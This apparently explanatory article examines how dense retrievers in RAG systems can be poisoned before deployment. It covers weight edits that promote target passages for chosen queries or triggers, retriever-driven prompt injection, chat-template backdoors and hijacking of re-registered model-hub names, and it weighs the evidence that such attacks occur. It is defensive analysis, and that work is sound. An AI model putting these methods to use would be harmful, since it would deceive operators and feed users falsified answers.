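# How a retriever can be poisoned before deployment: model hubs, update pipelines and shopping platforms

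## Retrievers, checkpoints and what it means to poison one

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches documents for each query, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Organisations use RAG to give a model material it never trained on, such as this week's prices or an internal manual. Many retrievers are dense, which means they use a neural network called an embedding model to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers), then rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's.

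The language model receives only the few passages at the top of that ranking, so anyone who alters the retriever can change the answers without changing the language model, and sometimes without changing any documents. They can do this before the system goes live, while an organisation is still choosing, updating or tuning its embedding model.

### From corpus to answer

Before a RAG system takes any questions, its operator (whoever runs the service) assembles the corpus (the documents open to search) and cuts it into passages. The embedding model encodes each passage as a vector, and the operator stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the same model or a sister model encodes it as a query vector, which the retriever scores against the stored ones. The k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, go into the language model's prompt with the question. The number k is small.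 In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass on five passages from collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million.

The score for a query q and a passage d is

s(q, d) = cos(f(q), f(d)),

where f is the embedding model and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0. Length drops out, so only direction counts. Some systems rank by the plain dot product instead, and there length does count.

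The letter f appears twice because one network often encodes both queries and documents. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the more general form sim(f(q), g(d)), where the query encoder f and the document encoder g may be separate networks. Another common arrangement uses one network but puts one instruction before queries and another before documents. Sentence Transformers, an open-source Python library for embedding models, supports this with separate functions for encoding queries and documents. The two functions do the same thing if the model has no such instructions.

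### What a checkpoint contains

An organisation that adopts someone else's embedding model downloads a checkpoint, the saved files of the trained model. Sentence Transformers' *Creating Custom Models* lists the files the library saves for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular model. A single file holds the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The tokenizer files determine how text is split into the fragments the network processes. Other files list the modules in the order they run and configure the pooling step. A general configuration file holds the saved query and document prompts and the name of the similarity function.

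The network outputs one vector per fragment, and a pooling step merges them into one vector for the whole text. Sentence Transformers offers six pooling methods, including averaging all the fragments' vectors and keeping only the first or the last. Each method gives a different result from the same weights. A checkpoint can also include its own Python code, which the library runs only if the adopter explicitly allows it.

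So f in the formula is the full sequence of tokenizer, prompt, network, pooling and any rescaling of the output, not just the weights. A change to any of these can change the vector.

### Why a new model needs a new index

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) rules out mixing vectors from different models, or even different versions of the same model, in one database because their dimensions and geometry differ. An operator who changes the embedding model therefore normally has to run every stored document through the new one. For a public collection of 138 million documents, the paper puts this at more than ten hours on eight H200 chips, equivalent to over three days on one chip.

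Engineers have tried to avoid re-encoding every document when they upgrade the model. One approach is an adapter, a learned map that carries the new model's query vectors into the old model's space so that the old index can stay in use. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) gives Drift-Adapter as an example. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested five families of adapters and found that they performed poorly. In a typical upgrade, from MiniLM to bge-base, the old model already had 94.7% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results). A simple rotation reached 46.8%, and the best family of adapters reached 64%. An adapter beat the old model only when the upgrade was between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and the gain was negligible. They also found that an operator who wants to retire the old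 index ends up encoding every document, whatever the method.

These details determine which vectors come from the altered model. If one encoder handles both queries and passages, and the adopter builds the index after installing it, the altered model produces every vector in the system. The attacker can then shift the vector of the query, the target passage (the one the attacker wants ranked highly) or both. Xu and colleagues assume this situation, in which the victim downloads a checkpoint, indexes an unmodified corpus with it and runs the search locally. The attacker also has to re-encode the whole corpus to test each version of the altered model fully, so Liu and colleagues compared versions of theirs on a small stand-in collection.

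An attacker who replaces only the query encoder can change the query vectors but not the stored passage vectors, which still come from the original model. The change takes effect at the next query, without an index rebuild that might have prompted someone to test the new model. An altered adapter would act in the same way.

Someone might also replace a shared encoder but keep the old index. Search should fail if the new model is unrelated to the old one, since even purpose-built adapters perform badly. But a lightly edited copy of the old model may place query vectors close enough to their old positions for search to keep working.

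### Five degrees

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions (384 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2), but a two-dimensional example is enough to show how little an attacker may need. In this example, k is 1, so the language model receives a single passage. The query is at 0 degrees, an honest passage is at +20 degrees and the target passage is at −25 degrees. The honest passage scores 0.940 and the target 0.906, so the retriever returns the honest passage.

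If the query vector now turns by −5 degrees and both passages stay where they are, the honest passage is 25 degrees away and the target only 20. The two scores swap, and the language model receives only the target passage, although no text has changed. The old and new query vectors have a cosine of 0.996, so they would look nearly identical in a direct comparison.

| Query | Direction | Honest passage at +20° | Target passage at −25° | Language model receives |
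|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query, before | 0° | 0.940 | 0.906 | honest |
| First query, tipping point | −2.5° | 0.924 | 0.924 | tie |
| First query, after | −5° | 0.906 | 0.940 | target |
| Second query, before | +10° | 0.985 | 0.819 | honest |
| Second query, after | +5° | 0.966 | 0.866 | honest |

A retriever ranks passages by comparing their scores, so a small change can reverse the order when the scores are close. Half of the five-degree turn was enough to bring the first query in the table to a tie. The second query moves by the same amount but still returns the honest passage, because it started well away from the tipping point. Although this crude turn applies to every query alike, it changes which passage ranks first only for queries between the two passages that began within 2.5 degrees of zero.

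Rankings change only when vectors move relative to one another. If a shared encoder rotated the query and both passages by the same −5 degrees, the angles between them would stay the same, and so would the rankings. The example also slightly overstates the attacker's advantage. With k = 5, the target only needs to outrank the fifth-best passage, which is easier, but honest passages can then reach the language model alongside it and contradict it.

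### A definition in two conditions

A retriever is poisoned when an attacker has altered its parameters or configuration so that its rankings change for inputs the attacker chose but stay close to normal for all others.

The chosen inputs can be a list of particular questions, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, or any question that contains a trigger, a word or pattern that switches the altered behaviour on, as in that of Xu and colleagues. For a list of n target queries, Liu and colleagues express the first condition as a quantity to maximise:

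(1/n) Σᵢ |Rₖ(qᵢ) ∩ Mᵢ|

Here Rₖ(qᵢ) is the set of top-k passages for target query qᵢ, and Mᵢ is the set of passages the attacker wants in it. The expression is the average number of target passages that reach the language model.

The second condition is needed because a retriever that ranks badly on all queries would fail the adopter's ordinary accuracy test and not be deployed. However, some measures of "close to normal" are stricter than others. An average over many ordinary queries can stay the same while results for individual queries get better or worse.

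Four related attacks can produce the same wrong answer. One is corpus poisoning, which adds or changes documents without altering the retriever. The attacker writes a passage that an unpoisoned retriever will rank near the top. A filter or a reader may find the evidence in the text, whereas the evidence of a poisoned retriever is in the model. Attackers often combine the two, because a poisoned retriever needs a target passage to promote, and if the corpus has nothing suitable, the attacker has to insert one. Liu and colleagues allow the target passage to be either already in the corpus or inserted.

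Prompt injection is text that a language model takes as an instruction. It is distinct from retriever poisoning, which changes how passages are ranked. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by altering a retriever so that it fetches a planted passage instructing the language model to trust its sources without checking them.

Malicious code in a model file harms the adopter's machine when the file loads. The safetensors file format protects against this. As Dai and colleagues point out, it does not protect against altered weights, because poisoned weights are stored as numbers in the same places as any other weights.

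The remaining case is a poisoned generator, which is the language model itself. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the supplier of a language model trains it to leak the retrieved documents in disguised form whenever a query contains a trigger. The supplier has no control over the victim's retriever or documents, and both work normally. An investigator could distinguish this from a poisoned retriever by checking the retrieved passages. If the right passages came back and the answer was still wrong, the fault is not in the retriever.

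### Two hard cases

Suppose a company fine-tunes (trains further) an embedding model on its own support tickets, most of which happen to mention one vendor, and that vendor's documents then outrank better ones. Comparing rankings before and after might show the same pattern as in the definition, where results shift on some product questions and barely change elsewhere. Users are served as badly as they would be after an attack, but nobody chose those inputs, so the retriever is faulty and not poisoned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, likewise excludes flaws in design or implementation that cause failures without an adversary.

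Under this distinction, one of two identical checkpoints could be poisoned and the other merely bad, depending on how each came about. Examining the weights can't reveal whether the favouritism was intended. This hardly matters before deployment, since the adopter should reject both, but it matters a good deal when someone has to assign blame. A merely bad checkpoint also becomes a poisoned one if the company notices the favouritism, likes it and keeps it, because the favouritism is then deliberate.

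The other hard case is a checkpoint with untouched weights and an altered configuration file. It can count as poisoned, because the definition depends on the ranking and the configuration is part of f. In the two-dimensional example, if the query stays at 0 degrees, the honest passage has a vector of length 1 and the target passage has one of length 1.1, then changing the similarity function from cosine to dot product changes the ranking. The honest passage still scores 0.940, but the target's score rises from 0.906 to 1.1 × 0.906, or 0.997, which puts it above the honest passage.

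*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind on language models. It alters the chat template, a small program that ships with a model and formats the conversation before the model processes it. Across eighteen models with unchanged weights, a trigger in the user's message cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other messages. The nearest case for embedding models is an innocent mistake in a newly released model. A pooling setting left the prompt out of the calculation, so the model gave slightly different results in two software libraries. Hugging Face's *Patch Sentence Transformers integration*, a proposed correction, fixed the setting.

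Neither case shows that an attacker could poison a retriever through configuration alone. A chat template can contain conditional logic that keeps an attack dormant until the trigger appears. A pooling mode or similarity function applies to every text, so changing either would tend to disturb the whole ranking. Such a change easily meets the first condition, but the second looks hard to meet.

### Threat models and the three routes

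A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do. Without one, a report that an attack "works" has no definite meaning, since almost any system fails against an attacker with enough access. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of system, and the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place. They list model poisoning among supply-chain attacks, which reach the victim through a component someone else made. In a talk, Vassilev lists the attacker's capabilities as control over the training data, the model or the source code, or just the ability to send queries.

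Dai and colleagues assume an attacker who wants one particular question to return an answer of the attacker's choosing. The attacker can edit every weight of the retriever, publish the result as a drop-in replacement and put documents where the operator may later index them. The attacker cannot look through the victim's existing documents, query the deployed language model or view its instructions. The attacker also does not break into the victim's servers, so the attack depends on somebody downloading the altered model. Dai and colleagues call this a "pre-deployment supply-chain setting". Changing any of these assumptions changes the problem. For example, an attacker who cannot add documents has to find something already in the corpus worth promoting.

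Liu and colleagues use a broader threat model, in which the attacker can modify the retriever's parameters but cannot directly modify the language model. They list "poisoning a retriever checkpoint", "compromising the model update pipeline" and "replacing an open-source embedding model before deployment" as practical risks that would give someone this access. They also describe two typical scenarios. In one, the provider of an e-commerce platform alters the retriever in its own RAG system to promote particular items. In the other, an attacker uploads an altered retriever to a model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download checkpoints) and waits for others to build on it.

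The listed risks do not match the scenarios. Poisoning a checkpoint alters a file, which must still get into someone's system. In the model-hub scenario, it gets there through the hub, so this scenario matches the risk of a replaced open-source model. No scenario covers the update pipeline, which an organisation uses to retrain or refresh a model it already trusts. The e-commerce scenario does not depend on any of the listed risks, because the provider owns the retriever.

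An altered retriever can come into service if someone replaces an open-source embedding model with an altered copy, someone tampers with the updates to a trusted model, or a shopping platform alters its own. The paper's experiments start with access to the parameters and edit two open-source models directly, so they don't test any of these routes.

On the other two routes, the adopter of the retriever is deceived. A shopping platform's operator makes the change knowingly, and it misleads shoppers, or sellers whose goods drop in the rankings. This case also fits less easily with the second condition of the definition, that rankings for other searches stay normal. A platform that favours its own items in a few chosen searches fits well enough, but one that favours them in every search leaves no other searches with a normal ranking.

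## Replacing an open-source embedding model through a model hub

Anyone can download a popular embedding model from a hub, alter it and publish the result under a new name. An attacker can describe the altered copy as a useful variant, such as one tuned for Korean or legal text or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Users may then install it themselves, without the attacker breaking into any system.

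The attacker doesn't choose who installs the model, so they have to guess which questions the adopter's users will ask. A specialised variant makes this easier, since a Spanish legal model will probably be used for questions about Spanish law. Dai and colleagues also assume that the attacker can upload new variants over time, each with different target queries. Changing a repository the adopter already trusts counts as tampering with an update, which is a separate route.

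The hub route has become more practical because attackers can now edit a finished model directly. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier retriever backdoors mostly relied on poisoning the training data, which publishers of embedding models typically don't release. Editing needs only the weights, which anyone can download from the hub. Liu and colleagues edited bge-m3, a multilingual model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba.

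Dai and colleagues argue at some length that this could happen to real organisations. Their argument needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Adopters install third-party variants of known embedding models.
2. A publisher nobody has heard of can get them to install one.
3. Checks on the files do not reveal that the rankings have changed.
4. Ordinary benchmarks do not reveal it either.

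### How many adopters use third-party variants

Dai and colleagues count at least 355 fine-tunes of bge-m3 and 67 quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. They also count at least 161 third-party variants in the multilingual-e5-large series. For bge-m3 they give download figures for individual repositories, including these:

| What the variant offers | Downloads (rounded) | Repository |
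|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for Korean | 85,500 | dragonkue/BGE-m3-ko |
| Fine-tuned for Spanish legal text | 75,800 | dariolopez/bge-m3-es-legal-tmp-6 |
| Fine-tuned for questions about law in Spanish | 75,500 | littlejohn-ai/bge-m3-spa-law-qa |
| Fine-tuned for English legal text | 12,800 | mhaseeb1604/bge-m3-law |
| Quantized | 12,300 | Xenova/bge-m3 |
| Quantized, for French | 5,200 | NohTow/french-bge-m3 |
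| Quantized | 75 | doof-ferb/bge-m3-gguf |

They offer these repositories as evidence of demand and do not accuse any of them of being poisoned.

The figures are hard to trace. For the 355 fine-tunes and 67 quantized versions, Dai and colleagues cite the 2024 paper that introduced bge-m3, which can't contain a count of variants made afterwards. The numbers presumably come from the model's Hugging Face page. The download figures have no date or period, and the counter on a Hugging Face model page covers only the last month, so the Korean variant may have had 85,000 downloads in one month or in its whole life. The counter for FuriosaAI's *bge-m3*, another third-party version, stood at 25. The two Spanish legal models also have suspiciously similar totals, and one of them has "tmp" in its name. A script that downloads both could explain the similarity, but so could coincidence.

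Counts of derivatives also vary by source. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in the same month, according to Fortune (2026).

Dai and colleagues report that text encoders account for over 45% of Hugging Face downloads, the largest of the ecosystem figures in their paper. They present this as a result of their own analysis, but they cite a blog post, Bourdois's *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). The 45% covers only the fifty companies, universities and individuals with the most downloads, whose totals Bourdois collected on 1 October 2025. Those fifty accounted for 80.22% of all downloads from the hub, so text encoders' share of the hub's total could be as low as about 36%.

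The category is also much wider than retrieval. A text encoder is any network that turns text into an internal representation, and many encoders classify sentiment or find names in a document. Bourdois splits the 45% into general-purpose base encoders, at 22.3%, and encoders fine-tuned for a particular task, at 22.7%. Embedding models are the largest part of the fine-tuned group, but it also includes classifiers and taggers, so embedding models make up less than 22.7% of the fifty's downloads. Many of those downloads are of official models, since Sentence Transformers' own account is the most downloaded on the hub. Friedman likewise found, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, that only one of the ten most-downloaded repositories was tagged for text generation. These figures show that small encoders are popular, but they are almost no evidence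 of whether people get them from third parties.

The paper's other evidence has the same gap. Dai and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud service supports the BGE and GTE families of embedding models, but this shows demand for those families, not for versions uploaded by strangers. They also report that about 15% of enterprise AI projects rely on open-source repositories on Hugging Face, but that figure comes from a 2025 web article by the company Trax Technologies and covers every kind of model.

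Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring survey that the top 200 models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the more than two million models have fewer than 200 downloads each. The typical variant therefore has hardly any users. Yet the survey also found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that many of these developers adapt, compress and redistribute other people's models.

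Bourdois puts individuals' share of downloads at only 12.1%. He counts all-time downloads for just the top fifty. According to Bourdois, the study behind the 39% counts only downloads in the first year after a model's release. That favours recent models. Neither figure separates official embedding models from third-party variants, which is the distinction that matters here.

TechForDev's *BAAI bge m3*, a page that copies data from the hub, lists 16.5 million downloads for the official bge-m3 model and labels the figure all-time. The three most popular variants in the table add up to about 237,000 downloads, or 1.4% of that. The two sets of numbers may cover different dates and periods, so the true share could be several times higher, but the official version probably has far more downloads.

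Some adopters use third-party variants of embedding models, though most probably don't. Supabase, a database company, made Bourdois's top fifty chiefly through its very popular repackaged version of gte-small, a small model from the GTE family. But people who trust an established company's version may not trust one from a new account.

### Whether an unknown publisher can win adoption

Publishers don't seem to need to be well known for their models to be widely downloaded. Jonatas Grosman, who published fine-tuned speech models, was the most downloaded individual in Bourdois's data but had barely 300 followers on the hub. Falcons.ai had about 350 followers, and its detector for explicit images was the seventh most downloaded model on the hub. When a reader asked about this, Bourdois replied that he did not know who was using it so heavily. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized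 models, has become the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to the August report that Constellation Research quotes.

All of these publishers offered something that worked, and most of them built up their totals over years. An attacker can move faster by imitating a well-known release. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

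The repository differed from the genuine one by telling users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer describes no altered weights. The case was an ordinary malware attack that used a model as bait, and it had nothing to do with retrieval.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a near-identical malicious script. They were named after well-known models or supposed offshoots of them, and five of the six names included "GGUF", a common file format for quantized models. So criminals already disguise malware as a compressed version of a familiar model, which is one of the disguises Dai and colleagues expect for a poisoned retriever.

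The 244,000 downloads are weak evidence that people were fooled. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran the script. The repository reached its total in less than a day, and that total is nearly three times the Korean bge-m3 variant's, so a five- or six-figure download count can't establish that anyone uses a model.

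Even when nobody manipulates them, download counts are a poor measure of deployment. Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate the figures for small models, because a test server may fetch the same files every time it runs. The counts can also understate use, as when a company downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people from an internal copy. Because a download count only records requests for files, estimating deployment would require knowing how many requesters installed the model, built an index with it and made it available to users.

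An inflated count can still help an attacker, because a high place on a trending list brings real visitors. But adopting an embedding model takes more commitment than trying out a trending model, because the adopter has to encode the whole corpus with it. If the corpus is large, somebody will probably ask where the model came from before approving the expense. Perhaps nobody will ask if there are only a few thousand company documents, since encoding them costs very little.

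An attacker could also attract developers with a high benchmark score. Dai and colleagues note that developers look for models that score well on MTEB, a public leaderboard for embedding models. A carefully altered copy of a strong model would keep nearly all of the original's accuracy, so its publisher could truthfully advertise a good score.

This evidence makes it plausible that a stranger could get an embedding model into someone's RAG system. But it includes no known case of an organisation deploying an unknown publisher's variant in production, so this premise has the least direct support of the four.

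### What a file check examines

PyTorch, the software behind most embedding models, traditionally saves weights in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call Python functions. An attacker who hides a harmful call in the file can take over the user's computer as soon as the user loads it.

The safetensors format removes this danger because its files contain no instructions to execute. Each file has a header that lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file only copies those numbers into memory.

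Hugging Face also scans pickle files and displays the results. In an older revision of BAAI's *bge-m3*, one of the weight files is labeled "Safe" and listed with the three functions it imports, one of which rebuilds a block of numbers. The list helps detect malware, because a weight file has no good reason to import a function that opens a network connection. But a poisoned version of the file would import the same three functions as the original. Only the values of the weights would differ, and no rule about file formats could distinguish poisoned values from the original ones.

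The check works as its designers intended, but an adopter could misread "safe" as covering how the model ranks documents. Safetensors also protects only the file that uses it. The malware HiddenLayer found was in a separate script, so it could have been packaged with clean safetensors weights.

A strict policy on file formats might push adopters towards third-party versions. A March 2026 copy of the page for BAAI's *bge-m3* has tags for PyTorch and ONNX, another model format, but none for safetensors. An organisation that accepts only safetensors files would have to convert the official weights itself or use someone else's conversion. A stranger's conversion would avoid the risk of malicious code in the weights, but the weights might not be BAAI's.

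An adopter can learn more by comparing the variant's weights with the official ones, but how much depends on what the publisher claims to have done. If the publisher claims only to have converted the model at the same precision, the weights should match exactly, and any difference needs an explanation.

If the downloaded model is supposed to be a quantized version of the official one, its weights should differ from the official weights by no more than rounding would produce. Suppose the weights in one layer run from −1 to 1 and the publisher stores each as one of 256 evenly spaced values. The spacing is 2/255, or about 0.0078, so rounding to the nearest value changes a weight by at most half that, 0.0039. A change of 0.02 is too large to come from rounding. Practical formats use more complicated schemes, but the adopter can run the same scheme on the official weights and compare the result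 with the download.

A fine-tuned model has no comparable reference to check it against. Training can change any weight by any amount, so an adopter who finds a difference from the official model learns only that somebody changed it, which the publisher has already said. The most popular variants in Dai and colleagues' table are all fine-tunes, so adopters are also most likely to face this case.

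### What a benchmark average leaves out

In 2023 the company Mithril Security described PoisonGPT, a language model that it had altered to spread false information and uploaded to Hugging Face. According to Dai and colleagues, PoisonGPT showed that a model with small, precise changes can pass standard benchmarks with less than 0.1% loss of accuracy. PoisonGPT was a generator, so it is not direct evidence about retrievers. But any test that reports an average can miss a change that affects only a few inputs.

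If a benchmark has N questions and an alteration spoils the answers to m of them, the score falls by at most m/N. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, ten spoiled answers lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. m may well be zero. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user asks for a company's customer-support email address and gets the attacker's instead, and no public benchmark contains a question about that company's support desk.

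This argument assumes that the attacker can confine the damage to the intended target. Damage to an embedding model tends to spread, because the same weights produce the vectors for every query and every document. A crude alteration would therefore lower the average score, so an attacker would need a precise one to avoid detection. Dai and colleagues report that their edited retriever lost less than 1% on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, so precise alterations are possible at least in the laboratory.

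Benchmarks are even less likely to reveal poisoning in a variant than in a supposed copy of the original. Someone who tests a supposed copy of bge-m3 knows what score to expect and can treat a one-point drop as a warning. A Korean fine-tune should do better than the original on Korean and may well do worse on English, so the adopter will probably attribute a one-point drop on some benchmark to specialisation. There may also be few public benchmarks in the variant's field, which could be why the adopter wanted a specialised model.

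A test built from the adopter's own important questions would have a better chance of detecting the alteration, because the attacker's target might be among them. Dai and colleagues need their premise to hold only for standard benchmarks, and there it holds up well if the attacker is skilled enough to keep the alteration narrow.

### Official checkpoints

The attack may still be rare, since the download figures suggest that most adopters use official checkpoints. A rule requiring official checkpoints would prevent most attacks of this kind, though it is harder to follow when no official version exists in the language or file format an organisation needs.

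The attacker does not need to reach most adopters, however. Malware authors who steal passwords want as many victims as possible, while someone who wants to change the answer to one question about one company might be satisfied with a single deployment, if it is the right one. A variant with only 75 downloads could be enough. But the attacker can't steer the file to the right organisation, and a variant with few users probably has none worth attacking.

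Variants can also have variants of their own, so an adopter who avoids a suspicious model might still install one made from it, perhaps by merging it with a second model. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *BadMerging*, in which backdoors survived merging with success rates above 90%. It isn't clear that narrow edits to a retriever would survive as well. Bourdois found that Hugging Face's record of which models derive from which is often incomplete, especially for older models, which makes a model's ancestry hard to check. New derivatives also arrive faster than anyone could inspect them. Qwen alone gained 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026.

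### Why not just use malware?

Anyone who can persuade people to download a model can put malicious code alongside it, which is much simpler than poisoning a retriever. The code works within seconds on any machine that runs it, while a poisoned retriever does nothing for the attacker until the adopter deploys it, a user asks the right question and the corpus contains a suitable target passage. Malicious code therefore seems the sensible choice for a criminal who wants money quickly. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter used its top place on the trending list to steal passwords.

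Stolen passwords won't make a legal assistant cite the wrong precedent, or send a company's customers to a false support address month after month. An attacker who has broken into a server might be able to cause either by changing documents or search results, but would have to stay undetected on the server.

Malware is also easier to catch. HiddenLayer could publish the file hashes and internet addresses it found, and anyone can search their network for them. A poisoned retriever makes no suspicious connections and runs no extra programs. Malicious code will probably remain the more common attack through model hubs. Retriever poisoning is a concern mainly where somebody has a lasting interest in particular answers.

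### Has anyone found one in the wild?

The published case for the threat includes no poisoned retriever found in real use. To argue that the attack is feasible, Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 article by the security company JFrog about malicious models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists, along with PoisonGPT and *BadMerging*. A company created PoisonGPT and published an account of its own work, while *BadMerging* is academic research on merged models. Liu and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone republishes an altered retriever, but they do not name an instance. The seven malicious repositories that HiddenLayer identified all contained malicious scripts.

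None of this establishes that no case exists, and a lack of reports would be weaker evidence than it first appears. How much weaker depends on the chance that somebody would notice. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one poisoned retriever is in use somewhere, and that if there were one, the chance of a public report by now would be 10%. Hearing of no report should then lower their estimate only slightly:

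(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

If the chance of a report were 90% instead, the lack of one would lower the estimate to about 2%. The starting estimate of 20% is arbitrary, but the comparison holds for others too.

The higher figure may be more accurate for malware, since security companies scan hubs for it and victims notice when their money disappears. The lower figure seems more realistic for a poisoned retriever, because an operator would have to notice that a handful of questions return odd passages, rule out a bad document or an ordinary ranking mistake, and then suspect a model that had passed all its tests. Even an operator who suspected the model might conclude, if it were a fine-tune, that its publisher had trained it badly.

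## Tampering with the way a trusted retriever is updated

An organisation that accepts only official checkpoints avoids altered copies from strangers, but it still depends on everyone who can change the official one. A look-alike repository or a doctored variant works only if the adopter makes a bad choice at the start. In an update attack, the adopter chooses a sound model from the right publisher, and the attacker changes it afterwards. Any tests the adopter ran before the change were valid, but only for a version that is no longer in service.

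Liu and colleagues assume an attacker can already change the weights. How an attacker might get that access through an update depends on which part of the pipeline they target.

### From training data to the running service

An embedding model typically passes through six steps on its way into a company's search system. Different people can change it at each step, and the quality of the records they leave varies widely.

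| Step | Who can change the model | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can add to or edit the datasets | A saved version of the data, if the team kept one |
| Fine-tuning | Staff who run the training job, and anyone who controls their machines | The starting checkpoint, settings and logs, if the team kept them |
| Publication | Anyone with write access to the repository, and the hub itself | A history of changes, each under an account name |
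| Conversion or compression | Whoever runs the conversion tool | A new file that no longer matches the original byte for byte |
| The company's model store | Staff and automated jobs with write access | A version number and access logs |
| Deployment | Whoever can change the service's files or settings | A deployment log, which may give only the model's name |

The first two steps matter more on this route than on the hub route. Liu and colleagues point out that poisoning an open-source retriever through its training data is impractical for most outsiders. Someone inside the update pipeline, however, can control the fine-tuning. Outsiders can also contribute training data if a company retrains its retriever every month on customers' searches and clicks, since anyone can search and click. These outsiders couldn't see the rest of the data or test the result, so it is far from certain that they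 could produce a narrow change in the rankings.

A change at an early step also looks legitimate at later steps. If someone tampers with the training data, the publisher unknowingly trains on it and uploads the result from its own account. The upload history is accurate, and a digital signature on the file would be genuine.

### Loading by name and loading a fixed revision

Developers usually load a model from Hugging Face by a name such as BAAI/bge-m3, which gives the publisher's account and then the model. If they specify only the name, they get whatever the repository holds at that moment, so the same line of code can load one set of weights in June and another in July.

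A developer can instead specify the identifier of one commit, a saved state of the repository. Git, the version-control system behind the hub, computes that identifier from the repository's contents, so changing a file produces a different identifier. A request for a fixed commit either returns the original weights, tokenizer and configuration files or fails. Developers can also specify a branch or a tag, but a publisher can move either to a newer commit.

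Even with a floating reference, an update doesn't reach every adopter at once. A running service keeps the model in memory and normally looks for a newer version only when it restarts. Suppose a bad update stays on the hub for two days, and a server restarts once every 14 days. If the timing is random, the server has a 2/14 chance of loading the update, or about 14%. With ten servers that restart independently, the chance that at least one loads it is

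1 − (12/14)¹⁰ ≈ 79%.

That server would answer about a tenth of the queries, so a user who repeated a question might get a different answer. It would also keep the altered model until its next restart, up to 14 days later, even if the publisher withdrew the update sooner. Two days may be about right for malware that somebody reports. A poisoned retriever could easily go unnoticed for more than 14 days, in which case all ten servers would load it.

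An adopter who pins the retriever to one revision gives up automatic corrections, such as the repair to a faulty pooling setting. Someone then has to approve each new version. Busy teams may never do this, and others may approve every version without checking it.

It is hard to establish how many projects pin a model to a specific revision. The closest figure comes from *Model Namespace Reuse*, for which Saraf and Balassiano (2025) searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face. They found thousands of repositories that referred to names anyone could take over, but they don't report what share of projects pinned a commit. Even an exact count of public code would be a rough guide, because GitHub contains many demonstrations and abandoned experiments, while the most important systems are often private.

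### Re-registered names

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it and upload a model under the old model's name, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. Code that loads the model by name will fetch the new files.

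If the publisher deletes the account, adopters get some warning, because the model fails to load until someone else registers the name. They get no warning if the publisher first transfers the model to another account, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the model keeps loading and adopters have no reason to edit their code. If the old account is then deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the adopters' code loads the stranger's model instead.

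Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, and in Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. On both cloud services, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model with hidden code that gave them access to the environment serving the model. They then removed the code.

They replaced the missing original model with a different one instead of altering existing weights. They describe only their own demonstrations, none of which involved a retriever, and no attack by anyone else. To poison a retriever this way without breaking search in systems that kept their existing index, an attacker would need a lightly altered copy of the missing model.

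Loading the model from a fixed commit would have prevented the substitution, because the newcomer's repository doesn't contain the old commit. Loading a copy from the company's own storage, which Saraf and Balassiano recommend for sensitive systems, would also have prevented it. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks deployment of models whose publishers have disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained for anyone who loads models by name alone.

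### Stolen publishing credentials

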